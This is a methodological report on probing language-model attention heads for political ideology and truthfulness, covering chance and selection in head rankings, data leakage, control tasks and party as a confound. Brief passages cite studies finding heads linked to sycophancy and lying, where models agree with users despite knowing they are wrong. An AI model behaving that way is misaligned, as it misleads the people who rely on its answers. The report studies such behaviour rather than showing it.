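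*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports that probes on the residual stream and MLP outputs, as well as those on attention heads, did best in the middle layers of Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2. This is some evidence that the pattern applies to the whole model, not only its attention heads. A head in a middle layer may therefore score highly because the information is easy to read from the residual stream at that depth.

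The pattern comes mostly from small models. Kim and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger ones, and Nourji gives the same caution. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4 extends the range only a little, and its heads were selected by a different method. In Gemma-4, the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers than the abstraction-sensitive ones, so the best depth probably also depends on the concept.

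### What combining heads adds

Li and colleagues joined the activations of all 1,024 heads into a single list of 131,072 numbers and trained one probe on it. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 83.3% for the best head, a difference of about 13 answers on a test set of 1,184 pairs. If different heads held different pieces of the concept, the combined probe would have done much better than a probe on one head.

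The small gain that Kim and colleagues got from averaging predictions came almost entirely from the first few heads. Adding weaker heads did little harm. An average over 512 heads, half of those in the model, came within about 0.006 of the best single head in Llama-2 and Mistral, and slightly exceeded it in Vicuna. So even heads far down the ranking must contain a good deal of information about ideology, and much of it must be the same from head to head.

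*ATTNPO* (2026) also found that the benefit of adding heads levelled off quickly, though it scored heads without a probe. It measured how well a head's attention weights separated the essential steps in a model's written reasoning from the redundant ones. The best heads were mainly in middle to late layers. Combining a few of them helped slightly, but adding more brought no further gain or made the result worse.

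Popovič and Färber's probe was more accurate when given the separate contributions of many heads than when given the full state after the attention step, in which those contributions have already been added together. Two heads' contributions can partly cancel in the sum, which would hide information that was visible in each. Some of the advantage may also come from the researchers having many more numbers from which to select the best 3,000 when the contributions were separate.

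### What a more flexible probe adds

Kim and colleagues tried a small neural network in place of the linear probe, and the best scores for ideology hardly changed. But they compared only the best heads, so the network could still change the scores of weaker ones.

Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, found such a change when they probed Llama-2-7B for truthfulness using a probe with one extra layer between the activation and the prediction. The improvement over a linear probe was largest in the model's first six layers, and they concluded that information about truthfulness was spread over many more heads than linear probes had suggested.

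The two findings are compatible if the best heads hold the concept in a linear form and many early heads hold it in a nonlinear form. A linear ranking would then identify the heads where the concept is easiest to read, but would undercount the heads that contain it.

The extra layer may not account for the whole effect, because Hoscilowicz and colleagues' method also averages the activations over several tokens at the end of the answer. Flexible probes also need more data. When the researchers tried still larger networks, the results got worse, probably because the networks overfitted the small dataset.

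A linear concept can also need more than one direction. After training their probe on the best head for truthfulness, Li and colleagues trained a second probe whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, and it still did better than chance. A single probe may therefore not capture everything about truthfulness that a linear method could find in that head.

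## How much of a head's score is chance or selection?

Each head's score is estimated from a limited number of examples, so chance can raise or lower it. Ranking the heads then favors those whose scores were raised by chance. For US politicians, the combined effect of chance and selection is far too small to explain a correlation of 0.85, but it can easily determine which head ranks first.

### The best of 1,024 useless heads

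Suppose that no head in Llama-2 held any information about ideology. Each probe's predictions would then be in an order unrelated to the true one. The Spearman correlation over n politicians would vary around zero, with a standard deviation of

1 / √(n − 1)

With 276 politicians in each half of the data, this is 1/√275, or about 0.060. Averaging two independent correlations would reduce it by a factor of √2, to about 0.043.

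Any one useless head would therefore rarely score above 0.1. But the largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 1,024 useless heads would be about 3.2 × 0.043 = 0.14.

This calculation is rough because neither the halves nor the heads are independent. Each half trains the probe that makes predictions for the other half, so both probes predict better if one of a head's numbers happens to rise with the scores in both halves, and worse if it rises in one half and falls in the other. The standard deviation of the average is therefore between 0.043 and 0.060, and the best head's score could be as high as 0.19. However, chance tends to raise or lower the scores of heads that read the same stream together, so the 1,024 heads count as fewer than 1,024 independent ones. If they amounted to 100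 independent heads, the best score would be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, or between 0.11 and 0.15.

Kim and colleagues tested this directly by randomly reassigning the DW-NOMINATE scores among the politicians and retraining the probes. The correlations were 0.152 in Llama-2, 0.140 in Mistral and 0.156 in Vicuna. The researchers describe these figures as chance performance without saying which heads they come from. They almost certainly come from the best heads, since an average over all heads would be close to zero and the same table reports best-head scores for the real labels. Read this way, the results agree with the rough calculation.

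The shuffled-label baseline is a threshold for the real score to exceed, not an amount to subtract from it. Subtracting 0.15 from a head's score of 0.854 would overstate the role of chance, because a strong correlation varies much less from sample to sample than one near zero.

The best score expected by chance depends heavily on the number of examples. For the 695 members of the European Parliament, the same calculation gives between 0.12 and 0.17, so even Llama-2's weak best score of 0.415 is well above chance. With 40 politicians, split into two halves of 20, the best of 1,024 useless heads would score roughly 0.5 or more, which a researcher might well mistake for real predictive ability.

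### Comparing like with like

One shuffle gives only one example of the scores chance can produce, so a better test is to shuffle the labels 1,000 times and record the best head's score each time. If the real best score is higher than all 1,000, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Each shuffle should use the same reordered labels for every head. This preserves the tendency of similar heads to score well by chance on the same shuffle, so the researcher doesn't need to assume that the heads are independent.

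The test takes little compute for ridge probes. The labels appear only at the end of the ridge formula, so the computer can calculate the rest once for each head and each half, then reuse it for all 1,000 shuffles.

Comparing the best real score with the average shuffled one is a common mistake, because it ignores how much choosing the best raises a score. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on whole layers to predict whether a model's answers to medical questions were correct. With shuffled labels, the average AUC over all layers was 0.488, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance. The best layer's AUC averaged about 0.56, ranging from 0.497 to 0.622 depending on the model and the style of the question. Choosing the best layer therefore raised the shuffled score by about 0.07, even though a model has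 far fewer layers than heads. The real probes scored between 0.710 and 0.770, which still beats chance, but by less than a comparison with 0.488 suggests.

The same applies to any other choice a researcher makes after seeing the results. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) picked out four heads in Gemma 4 31B by ablation, then found that all four were among the top 38 of 192 heads on a measure of text copying. The probability that four random heads would all rank that high is 0.0013. But the researchers could also have used two other measures or two other cutoffs. When they let each random shuffle use its most favourable combination of measure and cutoff, the probability rose to 0.0133, which is about ten times higher but still low.

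### Why the winner's score is too high

Cross-validation tests each probe on politicians it wasn't fitted to. But the researcher uses those same predictions to pick the best head and has no unused politicians left to test it on, so that head's score can still be inflated by chance.

A correlation of about 0.85 over 552 politicians has a typical error of about 0.014, by a standard approximation. Some of this error is common to all heads. For example, if the sample includes many politicians who are hard to place, every head will score a little worse. The rest is specific to each head and can change the ranking.

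If 100 heads all had a correlation of exactly 0.83 on an unlimited supply of politicians, and the error specific to each head were typically 0.01, the best of the 100 would score about 0.855. The ranking would look plausible and have a clear winner, but its order would be entirely due to chance, and the winner would score about 0.83 on new politicians. Real heads do differ in quality, so Kim and colleagues' best scores are probably inflated by less than in this example.

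An error of 0.01 in the scores could easily reorder the top heads. In Llama-2, the best head scores 0.009 above the second, and the next nine are all within 0.007 of each other. The gap between the top two heads is 0.001 in Mistral and 0.0003 in Vicuna.

Kim and colleagues also used the same politicians to choose λ and K, the number of heads to average, which inflates the scores a little more. When they tested the averages in another round of cross-validation, Llama-2's best head scored 0.8537, compared with 0.8536 originally. The second round used the same 552 politicians, so it can't rule out selection bias. Nourji also retested his best heads on the same legislators he had used to select them.

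Nested cross-validation removes this bias by repeating every choice without the politicians used for the final test:

1. Set aside a fifth of the politicians, about 110 people.
2. Using only the other 442, choose λ, score every head by ordinary cross-validation and pick the best one.
3. Train that head's probe on all 442 and compute its correlation on the 110.
4. Repeat with each of the other fifths set aside, and average the five correlations.

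The result estimates how well the whole procedure, including the choice of head, would work on new politicians. It isn't the score of any one head, since each of the five rounds may pick a different one. If they do, that is a reason not to attach much importance to the top-ranked head.

A simpler option is to reserve one group of examples until every choice is final. *Before the Choice* (2026) bases its main verdict only on a locked test set of this kind, and reports the result as insufficient if the set has too few usable examples. It requires the probe to beat four baselines, one of which is the best of three permutations. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data 10,000 times and picking the best permutation again each time, so the margin of error also accounts for that choice.

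### How stable is the ranking?

Part of the luck in a ranking comes from how the examples are randomly split. Researchers can reduce this by repeating the cross-validation with, say, 100 different splits and averaging each head's scores. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) repeats four-fold cross-validation ten times and corrects its 120 significance tests for multiple comparisons. But it treats the ten repetitions as separate data points, even though they all reuse the same examples. Repeating the splits doesn't measure how much the results would change with different examples.

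The bootstrap addresses that question. The researcher keeps each politician's held-out predictions, draws 552 politicians at random with replacement, and ranks the heads again on this new sample, in which some politicians appear several times and others not at all. After 1,000 such draws, each head has a range of ranks. If a head comes first in the original data but anywhere from first to twentieth in 95% of the draws, "one of the top twenty" is a fair description of it and "the best head" isn't. (Drawing the sample before the cross-validation would be a mistake, because copies of one politician could then land in both the training and the test half.)

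The broad pattern of the head map seems very stable. Nourji compared the map for the 116th Congress with those for three Congresses from about two decades earlier, which had mostly different members. The rank correlation between the maps, over all the heads in a model, was between 0.95 and 0.99. When he shuffled the labels, he found no stable ranking. The division into predictive and unpredictive heads therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of politicians. Still, a correlation over 1,024 heads can be this high even if the top ten are ranked very differently in each map.

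Comparing lists of top heads also requires a baseline. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that the 15 most important heads for sycophancy in a small Gemma model included 13 of the 15 most important for lying. Two random sets of 15 from the model's 208 heads would share about one. That baseline might be too low, because the important heads for both tasks could be concentrated in the same few layers. The researchers therefore also shuffled heads only within their layers, and the overlap remained far above chance in all eight models they tested this way.

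Four heads appear in the top tens of both Llama-2 and Vicuna. Two lists of ten heads chosen at random would share about 0.1 heads on average. If each list keeps its number of heads per layer and only the choice of heads within each layer is random, the expected overlap rises to about 0.2, still far below four.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) also shuffles within layers, because heads in a layer share their inputs and treating each head as separate evidence exaggerates significance. Such precautions aren't yet universal. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) gives confidence intervals and corrects for multiple tests in his newer experiments, but acknowledges that he hasn't fully done either for his earlier results on transferring head activations between prompts.

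### When the folds aren't separate

Held-out scores are only meaningful if the test examples are really new to the probe. In the truthfulness data, each question has about seven answers, and Li and colleagues may not have kept them together when they split the data. If they didn't, then for a typical test answer, about five of the six other answers to the same question were in the training set. The chance that none of them was is less than 1 in 10,000.

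If two true answers to a question are worded almost identically, and one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe could classify the second correctly because its activation is close to one the probe was fitted on. This is called leakage, and it can happen even if the probe has learned nothing that true answers to different questions have in common.

Grouped cross-validation prevents this leakage by assigning whole questions to folds. With five folds, each would contain about 163 questions and all their answers, so every test question would be new to the probe. Uncertainty estimates should also treat each question and its answers as a unit. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) splits its data by question and resamples whole questions in its bootstrap, because answers to the same question aren't independent. An earlier paper on the same model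 had inflated results because of leakage between related training and test rows.

The damage from leakage varies enormously:

- *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found AUCs close to 1.0 in control experiments that should have contained no signal. Some activations were exact duplicates, and ordinary cross-validation had put copies in both the training and test folds. Grouping the duplicates fixed the problem.
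- *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) probed a model on questions about scientists, with several questions per person. In one comparison, the AUC was 0.917 with a random split and 0.908 when all the questions about a person stayed together.
- *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) grouped all the variants of each problem, and the AUC changed by no more than 0.003 in any of its five models.

Leakage can even lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the examples came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. After a random split, a probe that matched a test example to its twin in the training set would give the wrong answer, and accuracy at layer 8 was only 24.4%. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 56%. The paper concludes that scores from a leaky split should not be used to choose a layer, and the same must be true of heads.

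These cases don't show how much leakage contributed to the 83.3% accuracy of Li and colleagues' best head, but repeating the ranking with grouped folds would. The ideology data have less of this problem because each prompt names a different politician. But a researcher who pooled several Congresses would include many politicians more than once, usually with similar scores, and would need to group the prompts by person.

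### What counts as guessing?

A truthfulness probe can reach 56% accuracy by always predicting "false". This majority-class baseline is a fairer comparison than the 50% that Li and colleagues used.

On a test set of about 1,184 pairs, chance typically shifts a probe's accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points. Even if 1,024 useless probes averaged 56%, the best would probably reach only about 61%. The best real head scores far higher. But a head with 57% accuracy may contain no information about truth, even though it would look 7 points better than chance on a map whose scale starts at 50%.

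Researchers can account for unequal classes by using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true answers and the accuracy on false ones. A probe that always predicts "false" gets 0% on the true answers and 100% on the false ones, so it scores 50% whatever the class sizes. AUC is also 0.5 for a constant prediction.

Even these baselines assume that someone who couldn't understand the text would have to guess. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers in several datasets and found that it could often predict the labels, including in TruthfulQA. The problem was much worse in HaluEval QA, where the classifier reached an AUC of 0.973, while in PIQA it reached only 0.509. Where surface features predict the labels, this classifier's score is a more demanding baseline than the majority class.

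### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could do well if the activations encoded parts of speech, or if they only identified the word and the probe learned which part of speech that word usually had.

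Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe could memorise by giving each distinct word a random tag and using that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence, for instance. This control task has no linguistic content, so a probe can learn it only by identifying words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

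| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy of the two layers, perhaps because individual words were easier to identify there, but it had the lower selectivity. A ranking of heads could be misleading for the same reason if some heads score well by making names easy to identify.

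Shuffling the ideology labels tests much less than a control task does. In Hewitt and Liang's data, most words in the test set had also appeared in training, so a probe could score well by memorising their tags. The best possible accuracy on a control task is roughly the share of test words that the probe has already seen. In the ideology data, each politician's name appears in only one prompt, so the names in the test half are new. Their shuffled labels are also unrelated to those in the training half, so memorising the training labels can't help the probe beat chance. A low shuffled score is therefore guaranteed, apart from luck and selection, even if the probe has a large capacity to memorise.

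*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to the inputs. This leaves out the distinction Hewitt and Liang draw between their method, which randomises labels by word, and earlier work that randomised the label of every example separately.

A proper control task for ideology would need more than one prompt per politician. A researcher could write ten differently worded prompts for each politician, give each politician one random score, and split each politician's prompts between the training and test sets. If a head scored well, a probe could easily recognise the politician from that head's activations. For the real ideology scores, all ten prompts should stay in the same fold, so that recognising a politician from training wouldn't help the probe.

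*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word a single fixed tag, when a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method was 74.48% accurate on a control task, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although its other tests suggested otherwise. It questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, rather than partly from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations, instead of only how accurate it is, and argues that this removes the need to tune probes for selectivity.

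These objections concern how to interpret control tasks, and researchers can still design one to test for a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether activation patching with a given hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which tests how well the probe can identify positions. Another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so they must detect more than position. For lawmakers, the equivalent control would shuffle ideology scores only within each party.

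## Does a predictive head carry the concept or something that goes with it?

A probe learns whatever in a head's activation helps predict the label. If a simpler variable correlates with the concept in the data, the probe can score well by using that variable, called a confound, instead. For members of Congress, the obvious confound is party. Nearly all the liberal members are Democrats and nearly all the conservative ones are Republicans, so a head that encoded a member's party and nothing else about their politics would still predict ideology well. Shuffling the labels can't detect this, because it breaks the labels' link to party as well as to ideology.

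The label partly measures party. DW-NOMINATE gives similar scores to legislators who vote together, and they mostly belong to the same party. Its main dimension can be read as a scale from strong loyalty to one party, through weak loyalty to either, to strong loyalty to the other. Political scientists have the same difficulty with ideology estimates based on surveys, campaign contributions or social media. Most of these estimates separate legislators by party well but distinguish less well between members of the same party.

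### What party alone would score

A short calculation gives the highest rank correlation possible if a head encoded only party. The calculation is original to this report and doesn't come from Kim and colleagues or Nourji.

Suppose a large, hypothetical group of politicians is split evenly between the parties, with every Democrat to the left of every Republican. Each politician has a true rank between 0 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative). The Democrats fill the range from 0 to 0.5, averaging 0.25, and the Republicans fill the rest, averaging 0.75.

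Numbers spread evenly over a range of length L have a variance of L²/12. The variance of all the ranks is therefore 1/12, and the variance within each party is (1/2)²/12 = 1/48. The gap between the parties contributes the remaining 0.25² = 1/16, because each party's average is 0.25 away from the overall average. So three-quarters of the variance in rank lies between the parties.

Now suppose that a probe's predictions also put every Democrat to the left of every Republican, and that their rank correlation with the true scores within each party is r. The covariance between the predicted and true ranks is then 1/16 + r/48. Dividing by 1/12 gives the overall rank correlation:

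ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

| Correlation within each party | Overall score |
|---|---|
| −1 (exactly the wrong order) | 0.50 |
| 0 (random order) | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 1 (exactly the right order) | 1.00 |

A predictor that outputs only the party, with no order at all within it, does better than one that orders each party's members at random. All the Democrats tie at a predicted rank of 0.25 and all the Republicans at 0.75. The standard deviation of the predicted ranks is 0.25 and that of the true ranks is 0.289, so the correlation is

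0.0625 / (0.25 × 0.289) = 0.866

The random order scores lower because it adds variation to the predictions that has nothing to do with the true ranks.

The assumptions are close to reality. If the parties were split 55 to 45 instead of equally, 0.75 would become 0.74 and 0.866 would become 0.862. The news site WhoWhatWhy quotes a Pew Research Center finding that the least liberal Democrats and the least conservative Republicans in the House haven't overlapped at all since 2002.

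The best heads that Kim and colleagues found score between 0.846 and 0.861, so a predictor that output nothing but party would beat all three. Real probes, though, almost never produce ties. A weighted sum of 128 numbers comes out slightly different for every name, and because rank correlation ignores distances, even a tiny difference between two Democrats counts in full. If those small differences had nothing to do with ideology, the score would be about 0.75. The formula therefore gives the correlation within each party that a head would need to reach its reported score, provided that it separates the parties perfectly:

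| Model | Best head | Needed within each party | Average of top 32 heads | Needed within each party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.854 | 0.42 | 0.870 | 0.48 |
| Mistral | 0.846 | 0.38 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| Vicuna | 0.861 | 0.44 | 0.885 | 0.54 |

A head that puts some politicians on the wrong side needs a higher correlation within the parties to make up for it. If Llama-2's best head misplaced 4% of each party, it would need a within-party correlation of about 0.54 instead of 0.42.

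These figures show what could produce the scores, but they don't establish what the heads contain. A head can score 0.85 by separating the parties cleanly and ordering the members within each party fairly weakly, so the score doesn't imply a nearly complete ordering of Congress from left to right. The within-party correlation needed is also an average over the two parties, so it could be 0.8 among Democrats and zero among Republicans. It needn't come from ideology either, since a head that represented a member's state, seniority or fame might order the members of a party to some extent if those traits correlate with their voting records.

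### How much of DW-NOMINATE is party?

We can also compare a probe's R² with the R² of party alone. Predicting the Democratic average for every Democrat and the Republican average for every Republican gives an R² equal to the share of the variance that lies between the parties.

*How Congress Became a Partisan Battlefield* (2026), an example paper for a university course in data analysis, provides most of the necessary numbers for the House from Voteview's data. In the most recent Congress it covers, the average score was −0.386 for Democrats and 0.527 for Republicans, a gap of 0.913. Over the whole period since 1947, the standard deviations within the parties were 0.167 and 0.177. For two equal parties, the share of the variance that party explains is

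(0.913/2)² / [(0.913/2)² + (0.167² + 0.177²)/2] = 0.208 / 0.238 = 88%

The true share is probably higher, because both parties moved during those decades, which makes the standard deviations larger than in any single Congress. The paper also reports that in the 2020s, 90% of Democrats were left of −0.238 and 90% of Republicans were right of 0.307. If the scores within each party follow a bell curve, these figures imply standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.17, and the share rises to 91%.

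The best probes in Kim and colleagues' three models had an R² of 0.821 to 0.832. Predictions based only on each member's party would do better on this measure too.

The estimate comes from a later Congress than the 116th and leaves out the Senate, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. With the larger standard deviations, the gap between the parties would have to shrink from 0.91 to about 0.73 before party explained only 82% of the variance. Anyone can compute the exact figure from Voteview's public file of scores. *Polarization in Congress* (Lewis, 2026) provides code that computes each party's average for every chamber and Congress, and adding the variance within each party would take only another line or two.

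### The sine check again

Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the label sin(10y), to test whether attention heads contain so much information that a probe could predict any systematic label. The best heads' rank correlations fell to about 0.55, with R² between 0.26 and 0.30. The researchers describe this as poor performance, but it is much better than they got from shuffled labels, which raises the question of why a linear probe can predict such a strange label at all.

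Party partly explains this. The sine is 0.66 at the Democratic average of −0.386 and −0.85 at the Republican average of 0.527, so the transformation swaps the two parties but keeps their centres on opposite sides of zero. A probe can use this separation simply by reversing the signs of its coefficients.

Party can account for only part of the probes' R², because each party's members are spread over a large part of a wave. One full wave covers 0.63 on the DW-NOMINATE scale, so many Republicans have a positive sine and many Democrats a negative one. If the scores in each party follow a bell curve with the averages and standard deviations above, party explains about 6% to 14% of the variance in the sine label. Moving the averages to −0.4 and 0.5 raises this to 19% at most, still below the probes' R².

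The probes must therefore also have found something that varies within the parties, plausibly the order of the Democrats. Most Democrats lie between −0.47 and −0.16, where the sine falls steadily from 1 to −1, so a probe that can roughly order them can predict it. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the best heads needed some correlation within the parties to reach their scores.

A cleaner check would use a label with the same average in both parties, such as a member's score minus their party's average. Party alone couldn't help a probe predict that label.

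### Party inside the model

Party can explain a head's score only if a linear probe can read party from the model's activations. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Nourji studied. Tam used probes to predict the party of members of Congress from 190,491 of their tweets, taking the residual stream at each tweet's last token as input.

The probes' AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14, and rose slowly to 0.945 over the remaining layers. When Tam asked the model to name the party of a tweet's author, it was right only 64.4% of the time. Many of the tweets have no partisan content, like the "Happy Festivus" that Senator Rand Paul posts every December.

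These probes read the whole stream rather than single heads, and the text was tweets rather than names. Each member also posted many tweets, so a probe could partly rely on an author's style unless all of a member's tweets were kept in the same fold. Even so, party becomes easy to read at about the depth where Kim and colleagues found most of their best heads for ideology. We would therefore expect the high scores in the middle layers if the heads there carried party.

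### Spelling names backwards

A politician's name may bring party, reputation and much else into the activations, whatever the model is asked to do with it. Nourji tested this with a name-only control. He used the same 552 members of the 116th Congress and their real DW-NOMINATE scores, but the prompt only told the model to reverse the characters in the name and output the result. It didn't mention politics, and the reply was still empty at the point where he recorded the activations. He then trained new probes on every head and scored them in the usual way:

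| Model | Best head, statement prompt | Best head, name-only control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.854 | 0.771 | 0.083 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.881 | 0.682 | 0.199 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.141 |

The probes keep most of their predictive power when the task has nothing to do with ideology. Nourji concludes that part of what the probes detect is tied to the politician's identity, and that this limits any claim to have found an abstract representation of ideology independent of identity. A probe can also evidently find information in a head that the task doesn't require, since spelling a senator's name backwards doesn't depend on knowing their politics.

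A probe that separates the two parties and orders their members at random would score 0.75. Llama-2's control score of 0.771 is barely above that, and the other two control scores are below it. A head that encoded only party, with 4% or 5% of members on the wrong side and a random order otherwise, would score 0.68 or 0.69. So the control scores could come entirely from party, whereas the scores with the statement prompt seem to require something more.

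Other differences between the prompts could explain some or all of the difference between the two columns, although Nourji suggests that political framing adds something beyond recognition of the name. The statement prompt contains the name twice and ends partway through a sentence about the person, while the control contains it once and ends where the model is about to produce the last letter of a surname. Information about the person may be less available at the end of the control prompt, or stored in a different form.

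A closer comparison would change only the political part. The prompt could ask for a statement about cooking by the same person and still begin the reply with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". If the scores stayed near 0.85, the name would account for nearly all of the result, whereas a fall to 0.7 would show that the political wording contributes to it.

Names could also help predict the label without any knowledge of the person. A first name often indicates gender and a surname may suggest ethnic background, both of which can correlate with party. Nourji lists names of people who aren't politicians among the controls still needed. Another option is to train a simple classifier on the letters of the names, without a language model. Its score would show how well the label can be guessed from spelling alone.

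Kim and colleagues raise a related worry, that the models may have memorised exact DW-NOMINATE scores, which probably appear in their training text. They reply that the same probes also predict the political slant of news outlets. Memorised scores would let a probe rank lawmakers correctly within each party, but memorised party membership would not.

### Is party really a confound?

One could object that party is a large part of what "ideology" means in American politics, rather than a distraction from it. Kim and colleagues cite research on "partisan sorting", in which Americans' party loyalties and views on issues have become aligned. If almost all liberals are Democrats and almost all conservatives are Republicans, a head that separates the two parties also, in a sense, separates liberals from conservatives.

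A researcher who only wants to know whether a model will treat a named politician as left or right may not care whether a head carries party or ideology. The distinction matters when someone applies the probe to cases where party is a poor indicator of ideology. A probe that reads party will tend to miss the difference between Joe Manchin, one of the most conservative Democrats in the 116th Congress, and Elizabeth Warren, one of the most liberal. It may also be of little use on an essay about taxes that mentions no party, or on text about a country with different parties.

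The distinction also affects how to word the result. An overall score of 0.85 is better evidence that the head separates Democrats from Republicans than that it places politicians on a scale from liberal to conservative.

### Scoring heads within each party

The simplest remedy needs no new data. For each head, the researcher takes the held-out predictions from the original procedure, computes the rank correlation separately for Democrats and Republicans, and averages the two. A head that encodes only party affiliation will have an average correlation of about zero.

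This can change the ranking as well as the scores. Suppose head A separates the parties perfectly and has a correlation of 0.4 within each. Head B puts 8% of each party on the wrong side but has a correlation of 0.64 within each. Both score about 0.85 overall, but B is much better at telling a moderate from a hardliner in the same party.

Even a good head will score lower within a party than overall, because members of the same party differ less from each other and errors in the labels matter more. Shuffling the labels within each party gives a fair baseline. Each half of the data has only about 138 members of each party, but averaging over both parties and both halves brings the best score expected from 1,024 uninformative heads back to around 0.14, as in the rough calculation for the whole Congress. A within-party score of 0.4 with the real labels would be well above that.

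However, the original probes may understate what a head contains. When about nine-tenths of the variance in the labels lies between the parties, ridge regression chooses its coefficients mainly to fit that gap. The activation could still encode the order of politicians within each party, along a direction that the probe hardly uses. Training a separate probe for each party solves this, but each probe would have only about 138 politicians to fit 128 coefficients, so the choice of λ would matter more than it did for the whole Congress. Alternatively, the researcher can compute each party's average label and activation on the training half, subtract these averages from the data, and fit one probe to what is left.

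Researchers also have to decide which party to assign each politician to. In its analysis of polarisation in Congress, Pew Research Center counted independents with the party they caucused with, and members who switched parties with the one they had belonged to longest. It made an exception for Justin Amash, who left the Republicans in mid-2019 and caucused with neither party for most of his final term. A few such cases among 552 won't change the scores much, but a paper should state the rule it used.

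Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji reports a correlation within each party. Kim and colleagues plot the predictions of the top 32 heads against the true scores and label several well-known members, including the moderates Manchin, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski. But famous politicians probably appear most often in a model's training data, so they may not be typical. Nourji lists party-controlled analysis among the steps needed before anyone can claim an abstract mechanism for ideology. This analysis would take a few lines of code on activations that both projects have already collected.

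### Adding party to the probe

A second remedy gives the probe the party and measures what the head adds. The researcher fits one model that predicts the score from party alone, and another that predicts it from party and the head activation together, with the ridge penalty applied only to the activation's coefficients. The useful number is the share of the held-out error that the head removes:

1 − (error with party and head) / (error with party alone)

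The correlation within each party is easier to interpret than the change in R², which can make a real contribution look negligible. If party explains 90% of the variance, a head with a correlation of 0.42 within each party would remove about 18% of the remaining error but raise the overall R² only from 0.90 to about 0.92.

The same method can control for several variables at once, such as state, chamber and years in office, but it attributes to them any information they share with ideology. Even a head that did carry a liberal–conservative scale would lose most of its apparent predictive power once party was in the model. The result is best read as a lower estimate of what the head encodes about ideology, and the original score as an upper estimate.

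### Choosing examples that break the link

Adjusting for party is only as accurate as the model of party's effect. Comparing members of the same party can avoid this problem. In the current Congress, a researcher could pair members who share a party, chamber and state and have served for similar lengths of time, but whose scores clearly differ. A state's two senators are a natural pair when they belong to the same party. The researcher would then count how often the probe places the more conservative member of each pair further to the right. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

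The ideal pair for telling party from ideology would be a Democrat and a Republican with the same ideology score. Such pairs are now very rare because the parties no longer overlap, but they were common in older Congresses. *How Congress Became a Partisan Battlefield* opens with Clifford Case, a Republican senator from New Jersey who in 1971 co-sponsored an amendment with Democrats to end US funding for military operations in Southeast Asia. A probe that tracks party should place Case among the Republicans, while one that tracks ideology should place him nearer the centre.

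In the 1950s and 1960s, the party averages were only about −0.2 and 0.2. With the same spread within parties as before, party would explain a little under 60% of the variance, compared with about 90% now. A head that depended on party would therefore lose much more of its score on those Congresses than one that followed the members' positions. However, the models may have read too little about ordinary representatives from the 1960s for the test to work. Region could also confound the results, because many of the conservative Democrats of that time were southerners, so a head that encoded a politician's region could predict well without encoding ideology.

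Invented politicians avoid both difficulties. The prompts could describe them so that party and positions vary independently, with as many Democrats against gun control as for it. But then the prompt states the positions, and a probe may detect the wording instead of anything the model has inferred.

### Several labels at once

The remedies so far remove one rival variable from a single scale. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work, including that of Kim and colleagues, for placing left and right on a single scale at all. They argue that a party can be on the right in one respect and on the left in another. Their example is France's National Front, which many people call far right although it favoured left-leaning economic policies.

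Hu and colleagues replaced it with four:

| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They collected 970 news headlines on 17 topics and had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each. They looked for a direction for each concept in every layer of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the whole layer's activations at the last token rather than those of single heads.

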